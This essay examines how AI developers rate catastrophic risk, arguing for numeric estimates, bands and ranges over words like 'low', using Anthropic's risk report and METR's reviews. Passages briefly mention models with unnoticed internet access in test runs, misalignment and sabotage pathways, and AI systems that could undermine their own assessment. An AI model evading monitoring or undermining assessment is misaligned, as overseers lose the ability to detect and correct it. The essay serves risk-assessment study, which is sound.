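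Zvi also doubted that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. Its models had possible access to the open internet in more than 141,000 test runs, and the company found this out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search. He also objected that Anthropic had prepared for the eight pathways it listed, so its good answers on those eight are weak evidence about pathways nobody has thought of.

METR returned to the misalignment argument in October 2026 with a review it called "relatively lightweight", *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine its reasoning but did not have wider access to the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's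 comments but did not alter its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi summarised METR's position as doubting the methodology but agreeing that the risk was low.

In its earlier reviews, METR had also agreed with the rating while criticising the argument. This repeated agreement is somewhat reassuring, because METR has had access to non-public information and has been willing to criticise. But "low" is easy to agree with, since a reviewer who thinks the risk is 0.05% and one who thinks it is 0.8% can both endorse it without discovering that their estimates differ by a factor of sixteen.

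Numbers made a disagreement easier to see in a review that METR published in November. Anthropic had judged in August that AI was still below its threshold of doubling the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive non-public data and again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models of mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Zvi, METR estimated that a newer internal model was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by about 1.9 times, and possibly by up to three times, which readers can compare with the threshold of two.

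### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to numbers

Defenders of verbal ratings also argue that giving a number can imply knowledge that nobody has. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in detail in 2024 about estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argued that a forecaster has three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction. When they reposted the argument in October 2026, they said such estimates had become more influential but no more rigorous.

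Inductive estimates use past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%. The choice matters more for political events, and for extinction by AI there are no similar cases. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

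Deductive estimates use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and can count the objects. No comparable theory predicts how advanced AI systems, their makers and governments will behave.

Subjective estimates depend on the forecaster's judgement, and although some forecasters have good records on elections or wars, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that such skill carries over to an event without precedent. Scoring forecasts does little to show who is accurate about very rare events. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is 0.01% will almost always see the event fail to happen, and the hundredfold error will barely affect their score.

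They argued that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it must be able to explain the grounds for any number it uses. They had no objection to extinction forecasts as academic work, and accepted that these may help companies and other private decision makers. Their objection therefore applies to a regulator that bases a costly rule on a figure of 0.3%, but not to a developer that writes the same figure in an internal memo. Some harms that developers assess are also more familiar than extinction. Past attempts to make biological weapons, and trials of how much a model helps people with laboratory work, give at least partial evidence about misuse.

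Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting and whom Narayanan and Kapoor quoted, argues that forecasters can place even apparently unique events in a wider class. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, they could count past cases of failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency changes. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that extinction by AI is far less like any past event than a Greek exit was.

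The blogger Scott Alexander defended probabilities for one-off events earlier in 2024. He argued that such a number conveys the same thing as a word like "unlikely", but more clearly, and does not imply anything about the quality of the evidence behind it. He also pointed out that a person who gives many such numbers builds up a record that others can check. His arguments address the complaint that the numbers are meaningless, but not the complaint that policymakers treat them as if they came from a tested method.

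Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning also applies to verbal ratings. If past cases, theory and judgement cannot justify "0.3%", they cannot justify "low" either, since a person who writes "low" has made the same judgement and reported it less exactly. An explanation that a sceptic can examine satisfies Narayanan and Kapoor's demand. Anthropic tries to give one in its 186 pages, which would explain just as much if they ended with a number instead of a word.

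### What "low" leaves open

Anthropic's August report defined many of its terms. Zvi's account lists definitions of misalignment, pervasiveness, severity and the difference between known and unknown, but none of "low", "unlikely" or "somewhat likely". The report is therefore much more exact about what counts as misalignment than about how probable it is.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead use words mainly to describe what a model can do. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds mark levels of capability. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind gives a finding in each field, such as cybersecurity, on whether the model has reached a critical capability level, at which the company thinks a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. A reader can compare these findings with a written description of the capability, but cannot learn from them how likely harm is or what probability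 would be too high.

Undefined words matter most when a decision depends on the size of a small risk. Suppose a catastrophe would kill ten million people. A 0.01% chance means 1,000 expected deaths, and a 1% chance means 100,000. Benefits that justify the smaller risk might not come close to justifying the larger one, yet many people would call both "low".

Even careful reviewers use rating words loosely. In its 2025 review, METR called the sabotage risk from Opus 4 "low" in one place and "very low" in another, with no sign that it meant different things. Ten months later, a move from "very low" to "low" was among the main changes in Anthropic's risk report. A single word also doesn't show how confident its author is. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" in August, but rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic did so "with noticeably less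 conviction", because models had reached the top of its best tests.

Verbal ratings remain vague when an assessor multiplies the probabilities they stand for. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines "unlikely" as a probability of 0 to 33%. Two "unlikely" steps in a row can therefore have a combined probability anywhere from 0 to 11%, and three can have one from 0 to 3.6%.

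Anthropic did not adopt the IPCC's scale, but applying it to the table shows how wide a range of probabilities the words allow. The IPCC's "very unlikely" means 0 to 10%. If pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means at least an even chance, then the probability of severe misalignment whose harm is not prevented could be as high as 5%. Anthropic surely meant a much smaller probability, but readers have to guess how much smaller.

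Verbal ratings also make it hard to express how far the four lines of evidence against pervasive misalignment overlap. Suppose an assessor starts at 50%, and each line alone would reduce the probability to 20%. If the four are independent, together they reduce it to about 0.4%. If they all depend on one assumption, such as models being unable to hide misbehaviour, the probability could stay near 20%. Anthropic combined two ratings of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" into an overall rating of "very unlikely". Whether this was justified depends on how far the four lines overlap.

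Verbal ratings put risks in order, which lets readers check them for consistency. Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic had rated the risk from deliberately planted misalignment as "low". The total risk cannot be smaller than any of its parts, so the overall rating had to be at least "low", even if every other risk was "very low". Anyone could check this without knowing what probabilities the words stood for.

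### Words defined as bands

A developer can keep verbal ratings and publish a table defining them. The IPCC does this, and it separately rates its confidence based on how much evidence there is and how well that evidence agrees. Anthropic combined risk and confidence in August, when it raised its risk rating because it was less certain. With separate scales, it could have reported whether the risk seemed higher or whether it trusted its estimate less.

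The usual bands are too wide for the risks that AI developers assess. The lowest term on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, so 0.01% and 0.9% get the same label. The scale that US intelligence agencies use starts with "almost no chance" at 1 to 5%. A developer could put nearly every catastrophic risk in the bottom band of either scale, and the rating would stay the same even if the risk grew a hundredfold.

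The British government's National Risk Register, which compares dangers such as pandemics and terrorist attacks, has a finer scale. Its lowest band is below 0.2% and the next runs from 0.2% to 1%. Each likelihood applies to a described worst-case scenario over a set period, which is two years for attacks and five for accidents and natural disasters. AI developers would also need to specify a scenario and a period, because a 0.5% risk per model and a 0.5% risk per year differ for a company that releases several models a year.

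Aviation regulators require a failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they define as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can support such a claim by testing components and counting failures over many hours of use, but AI developers have no similar records for catastrophes.

A developer could still define its verbal ratings as tenfold ranges of probability. "Low" might mean 0.1% to 1%, "very low" 0.01% to 0.1%, and "negligible" anything less. Readers could then see roughly how much Anthropic's estimate changed when it moved from "very low" to "low", and METR could disagree by naming another range. Developers would also need less precision to choose a range than to give a single figure.

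These bands would still leave some problems. Experiments have found that readers often replace official definitions with their own sense of a word. Multiplying several banded terms also gives a much wider range than any one of them has. And an assessor has to judge whether the evidence is good enough to distinguish 0.05% from 0.5%, which it may not be for misalignment. An assessor who cannot choose between "low" and "very low" can name both, which gives a range from 0.01% to 1%.

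## The case for a single number

Even a risk rating that spans a tenfold range can leave a release decision open. If the highest acceptable risk from a model is 0.2%, a rating of "low" that covers 0.1% to 1% could support either releasing the model or withholding it. A single estimate of 0.3% is above the limit, which rules out release. The officers who sign may doubt the estimate, but they know which decision follows if they accept it.

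Numbers also let people compare risk between models and over time. Suppose a developer puts the risk from one model at 0.15% and from its successor at 0.6%. Readers can see that the developer thinks the risk has quadrupled, even though both figures fall in the same band. Numbers can also be combined to show a total risk that a series of "low" ratings would not. A company that releases six models in a year, each with a separate 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, accepts a chance of about 1.2% for the year.

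Numbers are also easier to refute, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). If a forecaster predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten, and the yearly total barely changes, everyone can see the error and look for its cause. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" fits almost any outcome. Developers would have to build their forecasting record on events less severe than catastrophes, such as successful jailbreaks.

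SaferAI, the AI risk management non-profit where Murray and colleagues work, argued in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that developers already rely on numbers without writing them down. It described a typical argument over whether Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are good enough. One person fears an attack that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of such an attack at about 5% with the safeguards in place and, when pressed, calls that acceptable. Further testing of the model would not settle their disagreement, which is about how much risk to tolerate.

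### The expected-loss rule

Suppose a developer must either release a model now or never release it. Call the benefit of release B, the loss from a catastrophe L, and the probability that the release causes one p. Holding the model back gains and loses nothing. Releasing it yields B − p × L on average, so the developer should release it if p is smaller than B/L.

If the benefit is 2 units and the loss is 1,000, the threshold is 2/1,000, or 0.2%. The units can be money, lives or anything else, as long as they are the same for both. The benefit and the loss must also cover everyone affected. A developer that counts its revenue but leaves out the harm to strangers will set its threshold too high.

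All three quantities describe the difference between two options. A developer can usually release later with better safeguards. Compared with that option, B is only the benefit of having the model sooner, and p is only the extra risk of not waiting. If three months of earlier use are worth 0.1 units, the threshold for that extra risk is 0.01%.

### Why the mean decides

Now suppose the judge is unsure how large the risk is. The judge thinks the safeguards probably work, which would put the risk at 0.01%, but sees a 10% chance that attackers will find a general way past them, which would put it at 3%. The mean is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.309%. The expected loss is 3.09 units against a benefit of 2, so the answer is no-go, even though the most likely risk, 0.01%, is one-twentieth of the threshold.

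Only the mean matters here, because the developer decides once and cannot learn more first. A judge who was certain that the risk was 0.309% would face the same chance of the same loss, and so should make the same choice. The spread between 0.01% and 3% would matter if the developer could run another test before deciding.

If asked for a "best guess", this judge may well answer 0.01%, which is both the mode (the most likely value) and the median (the value with half the probability on each side). An officer who compared that figure with the 0.2% threshold would release the model.

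The same thing happens when uncertainty is spread over a continuous range. Suppose a judge's median is 0.1% and the judge is 90% sure that the risk lies between 0.01% and 1%. If this uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that risk analysts often use for quantities spanning several powers of ten, the mode is about 0.014% and the mean about 0.27%. Only the mean is above the threshold. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a mode and an interval, then fit a curve to the answers and simulate many outcomes, so their calculation includes the unlikely high values. A developer that reported only the mode would leave those values out.

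A developer that wants one number should explicitly ask for the mean. One way to get it is for the judge to list the main possibilities, give each a weight and a risk, then multiply each weight by its risk and add the results on paper.

### Proposals for numerical thresholds

Developers could calculate B/L for every release, but safety regulators in other industries more often set a limit in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers how to do this for AI. A limit might state that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The paper argues for measuring the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

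Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable for such limits to decide releases alone. They recommended that companies set a risk threshold and work out which model abilities would push the risk above it. Companies would then rely mainly on capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's, because testers can measure abilities more reliably than risk. A company could also respond to a high risk estimate by telling its board or a regulator, or by ordering outside tests, instead of automatically stopping the release.

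Other industries already set numerical limits on risk. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues calculate as one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. For each plant, British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

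American space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, roughly the same total. An AI developer with separate 0.2% limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and sabotage would likewise accept a total risk of about 0.6%.

These precedents do not settle which number an AI developer should choose. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Some regulators are also stricter than the expected-loss rule. Dutch nuclear regulators accept a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people, but only 1 in a billion for one that kills a thousand, so the limit is ten thousand times lower for a hundred times as many deaths.

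*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that each combined probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which are guarantees that a system will withstand a specified event. AI developers can rarely offer such guarantees, because they do not fully understand the inner workings of the models they train. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as an extinction risk, pointed out another difference in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*: in mature fields, the system under assessment cannot actively undermine the assessment.

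Later proposals have mostly kept numbers and added ways to produce them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends stating the tolerable risk as probability times severity per unit of time, such as less than a given chance each year of causing a given sum in damage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reported that a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society had favoured numerical risk tiers, with systematic qualitative analysis where numbers are inadequate. Touzet and colleagues suggested that developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate, and regulators compare it with limits that society has set beforehand.

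In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt to connect companies' thresholds to a common figure. For each kind of cyberattack, they multiplied the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success, with and without AI, and added up the differences. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. On their central assumptions, the developer of a model able to carry out a complete network intrusion would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to keep the added damage under $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion a year.

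Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, for illustration. They also did not base their proposed minimum standard on the dollar figure. Under that standard, a model would need stronger safeguards if it could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network even once. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. No earlier model had completed it. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any figure.

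### What developers and regulators had adopted by late 2026

As of December 2026, no leading developer appears to have published a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The policies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still described thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

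Google DeepMind has come closest to using the language of expected loss. Under version 3.0 of its framework, a model reached the cyber threshold if its help with attacks caused "additional expected harm at severe scale", but the framework gave no figure for "severe". OpenAI's High threshold for cyber risk covers abilities such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, Meta defines thresholds by how much a model would contribute to a catastrophic scenario. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found no numerical thresholds in Anthropic's criteria for ASL-3 safeguards.

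In December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced that it will not offer its most capable models for public download unless its assessment finds an internally documented "margin of safety", according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models*. Reuters did not report a probability that would define the margin.

Lawmakers have set numerical thresholds for the severity of harm but not for its probability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. UA.News' *Anthropic proposes blocking AI models over catastrophic risks* reported that in October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill with similar figures. Under the draft, a court could block a release if the risk was "foreseeable and imminent", which leaves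 the judge to decide how probable the harm must be.

An estimate of severity alone is little help in deciding whether to release a model. Under the expected-loss rule, a release worth $100 million to society would be justified even with a 9% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, because the expected loss is only $90 million. Few regulators would accept that, partly because the people who benefit from the release may not be the ones harmed by the disaster.

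The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets developers who sign it set their own criteria for accepting risk, which they must describe and justify. They must also estimate when their models will reach the next risk tier, and may give a probability distribution for the date. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and companies must set them in advance so that they cannot change how much risk they accept just before a release.

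Some of developers' reasons for avoiding numbers are unrelated to how useful the numbers are. SaferAI suspected that some companies estimate probabilities internally but don't publish them because numbers "seem unserious". The law may also discourage numbers. California fines a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, but does not penalise it for missing any common standard. A violation is therefore easier to prove against a company that promises to keep risk below 0.2% than against one that promises "acceptable" risk.

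### False precision

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in the Breakthrough Journal in November 2026, objected to "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk" and urged people to examine the actual routes to disaster and the assumptions behind the mathematics. The objection is justified for a bare figure of 0.309%, since nobody knows the risk to three digits. But if a developer reports "about 0.3%" and writes out the two cases and their weights, critics can examine its assumptions, including the 10% chance that the safeguards fail.

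That 10% is a weak point. If the judge had given the bad case a weight of 6%, the mean would have been about 0.19% and the decision would have been to release. People cannot reliably tell a 6% suspicion from a 10% one. But small errors near the threshold matter little. If the judge says 6% and the right weight is 7%, the release loses about 0.2 units on average. If the right weight is 30%, it loses about 7 units. A developer should therefore worry more about whether the estimate could be wrong by a factor of five than about its exact value.

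Rough numbers can also be enough to settle some decisions but not others. Anterola and colleagues' starting figure for the cost of cybercrime could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that whole range, the estimated harm from public access exceeded their $1 billion benchmark. Their verdict on limiting access to vetted customers depended on which assumptions they used.

SaferAI cited nuclear power as a field in which early estimates were poor but worth making. Making the estimates forced experts to publish their methods, which outsiders and regulators then helped improve. AI developers will get the same improvement only if they too collect data on failures and near misses.

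### Moving the number under the threshold

Companies have an interest in low estimates, and Koessler and colleagues warned that a threshold strengthens that interest. A company can use the uncertainty in the method to reach the result it wants, and the figure will look more objective than it is.

Very little pressure is enough to bring an estimate below the threshold. Suppose an estimate of 0.309% is the product of the probabilities of five steps. Lowering each probability by a fifth, a change that few reviewers would dispute, brings the estimate down to about 0.10%, half the threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggested giving the steps to separate assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much the model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it. They also suggested using outside assessors and having regulators check the results.

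Fixing the threshold beforehand also removes the temptation to look at the estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. Verbal ratings let developers adjust either the estimate or the threshold, and make the adjustment harder to notice. If a developer reports 0.17%, 0.18% and 0.19% for three releases in a row against a limit of 0.2%, outsiders have grounds for suspicion that they would not have if all three releases were rated "low".

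### Losses too large or disputed to price

The expected-loss rule requires an estimate of the loss, and people disagree enormously about how to value lives, future generations and political stability. Raising the estimate from 1,000 units to 100,000 lowers the threshold from 0.2% to 0.002%. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions like these, where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to measure.

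People can agree on a decision without agreeing on the size of the loss. With a risk of 0.309% and a benefit of 2 units, release is wrong if the loss exceeds about 647 units. Someone who puts the loss at 1,000 units and someone who puts it at a million can both vote against release, and only someone who puts it below 647 has reason to disagree.

A developer can also leave the loss out of the formula and set a limit on the probability of a specified event, as British nuclear regulators do for deaths. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* proposes this for harms whose severity is hard to quantify. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the limit, because the public bears the harm.

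Catastrophes also differ in size, so a developer may need to report several probabilities instead of one. A 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 units is an expected loss of 1 unit, while a 0.001% chance of losing a million is an expected loss of 10. A developer that reported only the chance of "a catastrophe" would give 0.101%, which hides that the rarer catastrophe accounts for most of the expected loss. Regulators in other industries commonly set separate limits for different numbers of deaths.

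Human extinction is the hardest case because some people regard the loss as effectively infinite. The threshold B/L is then zero, and the rule forbids any release that adds to the risk. But holding a model back can also risk extinction, for instance if a less careful developer takes the lead. In that case the benefits no longer matter, and the developer should choose the option with the lower probability of extinction. It still has to estimate both probabilities to do so.

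## The case for a range

Two judges can both estimate a model's risk at 0.309% but differ greatly in how certain they are. One thinks the risk is probably 0.01% but sees a 10% chance that a general weakness in the safeguards makes it 3%. The other is sure it is 0.309%. If the threshold is 0.2%, both should advise against release today, but only the first judge could learn something next month that reverses the advice. Officers cannot see this difference from the mean alone, but they can if each judge also states a lower and an upper value.

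### What the two ends can mean

People use a range such as "0.01% to 3%" to express several different things, and it matters which one they have in mind.

Sometimes the range describes a real frequency that nobody knows exactly. Suppose testers try 1,000 jailbreaks and three succeed. With 90% confidence, the true success rate of such attempts lies between about 0.08% and 0.8%. If they try 10,000 and thirty succeed, the range shrinks to between about 0.2% and 0.4%. Testers can make such a range as narrow as they like by collecting more data.

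When there is little or no data, a 90% interval can also describe an expert's opinion. The experts whom Murray and colleagues consult give such intervals and state how confident they are that the truth lies inside them. The width reflects the expert's uncertainty, not how much the quantity varies from case to case. An expert who gives both an interval and a best guess has implicitly described a probability distribution. The expected-loss rule still applies because that distribution has a mean.

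For a one-off event such as a catastrophe, it helps if the judge ties the two ends of the range to a fact that someone could discover. In the example, the judge would estimate 3% after learning that the safeguards have a general weakness, and 0.01% after learning that they don't. Colleagues can then ask what evidence would move the judge to either end.

In the most extreme kind of range, the judge gives a set of probabilities and prefers none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this to a committee in which each member has an exact opinion, but the committee as a whole has only the spread of those opinions. The probabilities have no weights, so nobody can calculate a mean such as 0.309% from them.

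Elga (2010) rejects this attitude in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but he gives an example that makes it attractive. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and "somewhere between 10% and 80%" seems more honest. Defenders of sets think that evidence about new technologies is often like this.

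Many people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In a problem Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the opposite. No single probability for blue fits both choices, but a range from zero to two thirds can explain them. Some later experiments found the pattern less common, and some economists think people simply suspect that the person offering the bet has an advantage. That suspicion is reasonable for a developer whose safeguards face attackers looking for the weakest point.

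### What a test is worth

A range is most useful to a developer that can still learn something before deciding. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much it could reduce expected loss if used optimally.

In the example, a release brings a benefit of 2 units and a catastrophe does 1,000 units of harm. Suppose a test could reveal for certain whether the risk is 0.01% or 3%. At 0.01%, releasing the model is worth 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 units. At 3%, releasing it would lose 28 units on average, so the developer would hold it back and gain nothing. There is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01%, so a developer that tests first can expect 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 units. A developer that cannot test holds the model back and gains nothing, so the test is worth up to 1.71 units. For the judge who is sure the risk is 0.309%, no result could change the decision,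 so the test is worth nothing.

The value of testing hardly depends on which side of the threshold the mean falls. If the first judge gives the bad case a weight of 6%, which brings the mean just under the threshold, releasing at once is worth about 0.11 units on average, whereas testing first is worth 0.94 × 1.9, or about 1.79. The test therefore still adds about 1.68 units. Testing first remains the better choice even though a small change in the judge's weight reverses the decision a developer would make without the test.

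A range that lies entirely on one side of the threshold does not justify a test in this way. If the risk were either 0.01% or 0.15%, the developer would release the model whatever the test found. If the range straddles the threshold, a test might change the decision, but officers also need to know how likely each end is. If the 3% case had a one-in-a-million chance of being true, the range would still run from 0.01% to 3%, but the test would be worth almost nothing.

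Real tests are also imperfect. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding which company AI projects to fund, treats the value of perfect information as only an upper limit on what an experiment is worth. Suppose red-teamers, who attack a system to find its flaws, would find a real weakness half the time and never raise a false alarm, and the developer releases the model if they find nothing. In 5% of cases, the developer then releases a model with a 3% risk, at an average loss of 28 units, which reduces the value of the test to 1.71 − 0.05 × 28 = 0.31 units. If the red-teamers would find fewer than about 39% of such weaknesses, the mean risk would still be above 0.2% after a clean result. The developer would then have to hold the model back whatever the result, so the test would be worthless for this decision.

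A developer can do this calculation before running the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) similarly recommends that a laboratory work out what claims an evaluation would support before running it. Three months of red-teaming that delays a benefit worth 0.1 units would be worthwhile at a detection rate of 50% but not at 30%.

A test must also measure what is in doubt. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* gives the example of a shadow run, which lets a company observe an AI system's errors but not learn its value to the business. Similarly, another test of a model's knowledge of virology would not show whether attackers can get past its classifiers.

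Someone must also be willing to act on the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examined a deployment in which evaluators produced findings every two weeks, but the firm changed its live system only three times in five months. This suggests that the firm lacked the capacity to make repairs more than it lacked information, though the pattern would look the same if the firm was bundling many changes together. A test doesn't help a developer that has already fixed its launch date, however wide the judge's range.

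### Multiplying uncertain steps

Developers who multiply the probabilities of an attack's steps can badly understate the risk if they use only a middle value for each step.

Suppose an attack requires three steps, and the judge's 90% range for each runs from 1% to 25%. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, the median for each step is 5%, and multiplying the three medians gives 0.0125%. But each curve has a long upper tail, which raises its mean to about 8%. If the judge's errors on the three steps are independent, the mean of the product is about 0.05%. Multiplying the medians therefore understates the risk about fourfold, and with six such steps the gap would be almost eighteenfold.

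The judge also needs a range for the product. Multiplying the three lower ends gives 0.0001%, and multiplying the three upper ends gives about 1.6%. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because the judge is unlikely to be that far off in the same direction three times. The correct 90% range is about 0.0008% to 0.2%.

Analysts usually find such ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each step from its curve, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to build a curve for the result. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses this method to combine experts' intervals for the steps of a cyberattack.

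Assuming that the errors are independent can change the release decision. The judge may have underestimated attackers' skill in general, which would make all three estimates too low. If the errors always moved together, the 90% range would be the full 0.0001% to 1.6%, and the mean would be about 0.6%. With a threshold of 0.2%, the developer should release the model if the errors are independent and hold it back if they are shared, even though the judge's three ranges are the same in both cases. Touzet and colleagues found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

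Splitting an attack into more steps does not necessarily improve the estimate. Murray and colleagues found that narrow questions are easier to answer and show where a safeguard would help most. But an expert who estimates the chance of a whole break-in can allow for routes that a list of steps leaves out. Experts may also imagine different methods of attack when they answer narrow questions, so the product of their answers may not correspond to any possible attack.

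The same mathematics changes the answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when there are so many stars where they could have arisen. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) illustrate this with a toy galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of intelligent life at each star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for each factor gives one chance in a billion per star, or about 100 inhabited stars, which makes an empty galaxy practically impossible. When they drew the factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy was empty about 21% of the time.

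The average chance per star is the same in both calculations, but the answers differ because all the stars share the same unknown factors. If one factor is tiny, it is tiny for every star. A developer's releases can also share an unknown. Over a hundred releases, each with an independent 0.309% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 27%. If all hundred instead depend on the same safeguards, which have a 10% chance of containing the general weakness, that chance is about 10%. A single number is enough for one immediate decision, but it can mislead a company planning a series of releases.

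Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applied the method to the risk of a catastrophe from AI that humans cannot control. Bates gave a best estimate of 1.6% and argued that the true risk was more likely than not to be below 3%. The 1.6% is a geometric mean, which gives little weight to a small chance of a high risk. In the release example, the geometric mean is about 0.018%, far below the threshold, so a developer that relied on it would wrongly release the model. Bates also recommended spending more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and the value of the test in the release example supports that advice.

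### Evidence for and evidence against

A range may be wide because the evidence conflicts or because there is hardly any. In the CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposed a way to tell the two cases apart. Policymakers would still ask experts how probable a disaster is, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

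Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You have evidence of a star on one side in six, so your Belief in a star (the share your evidence supports) is 1/6. You have evidence against a star on two sides, so its Plausibility (the share your evidence doesn't rule out) is 4/6. The gap between them comes from the three sides you have not seen. If you had to give one probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

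Belief and Plausibility come from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that lets people leave part of their judgement unassigned. Lohn suggests that experts divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will occur, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The first figure divided by the sum of the first two gives a probability.

A safety team could use this method to judge whether its safeguards have a general weakness. For example, it might assign 5% to evidence of a weakness, such as a jailbreak that nearly worked, and 60% to evidence against one, such as months of failed attacks. It would leave the other 35% unassigned because nobody has tested the newest kinds of attack. Belief in a weakness would then be 5%, Plausibility would be 40%, and Lohn's formula would give a probability of about 7.7%. The team could see that most of the gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from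 untested attacks, and so know what to test next.

The extra questions can also show what people disagree about. Lohn cites a study in which one group of forecasters put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and another put it at 25%. Mathematically, both groups could hold the same Belief of 0.05%. Their disagreement would then be about the evidence against catastrophe, with the sceptics having strong evidence and the worried group almost none. Lohn could not say whether this was true of the forecasters, because nobody had asked them these questions.

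The formula ignores how much an expert doesn't know, which is a serious weakness of the approach. An expert who assigns 0.1% to evidence for a catastrophe, 0.3% to evidence against it and the remaining 99.6% to ignorance gets a probability of 25%. An expert who knows a great deal and assigns 25% and 75% gets the same probability. A developer that looked only at the converted probability would treat the first expert's near-total ignorance as a very high risk.

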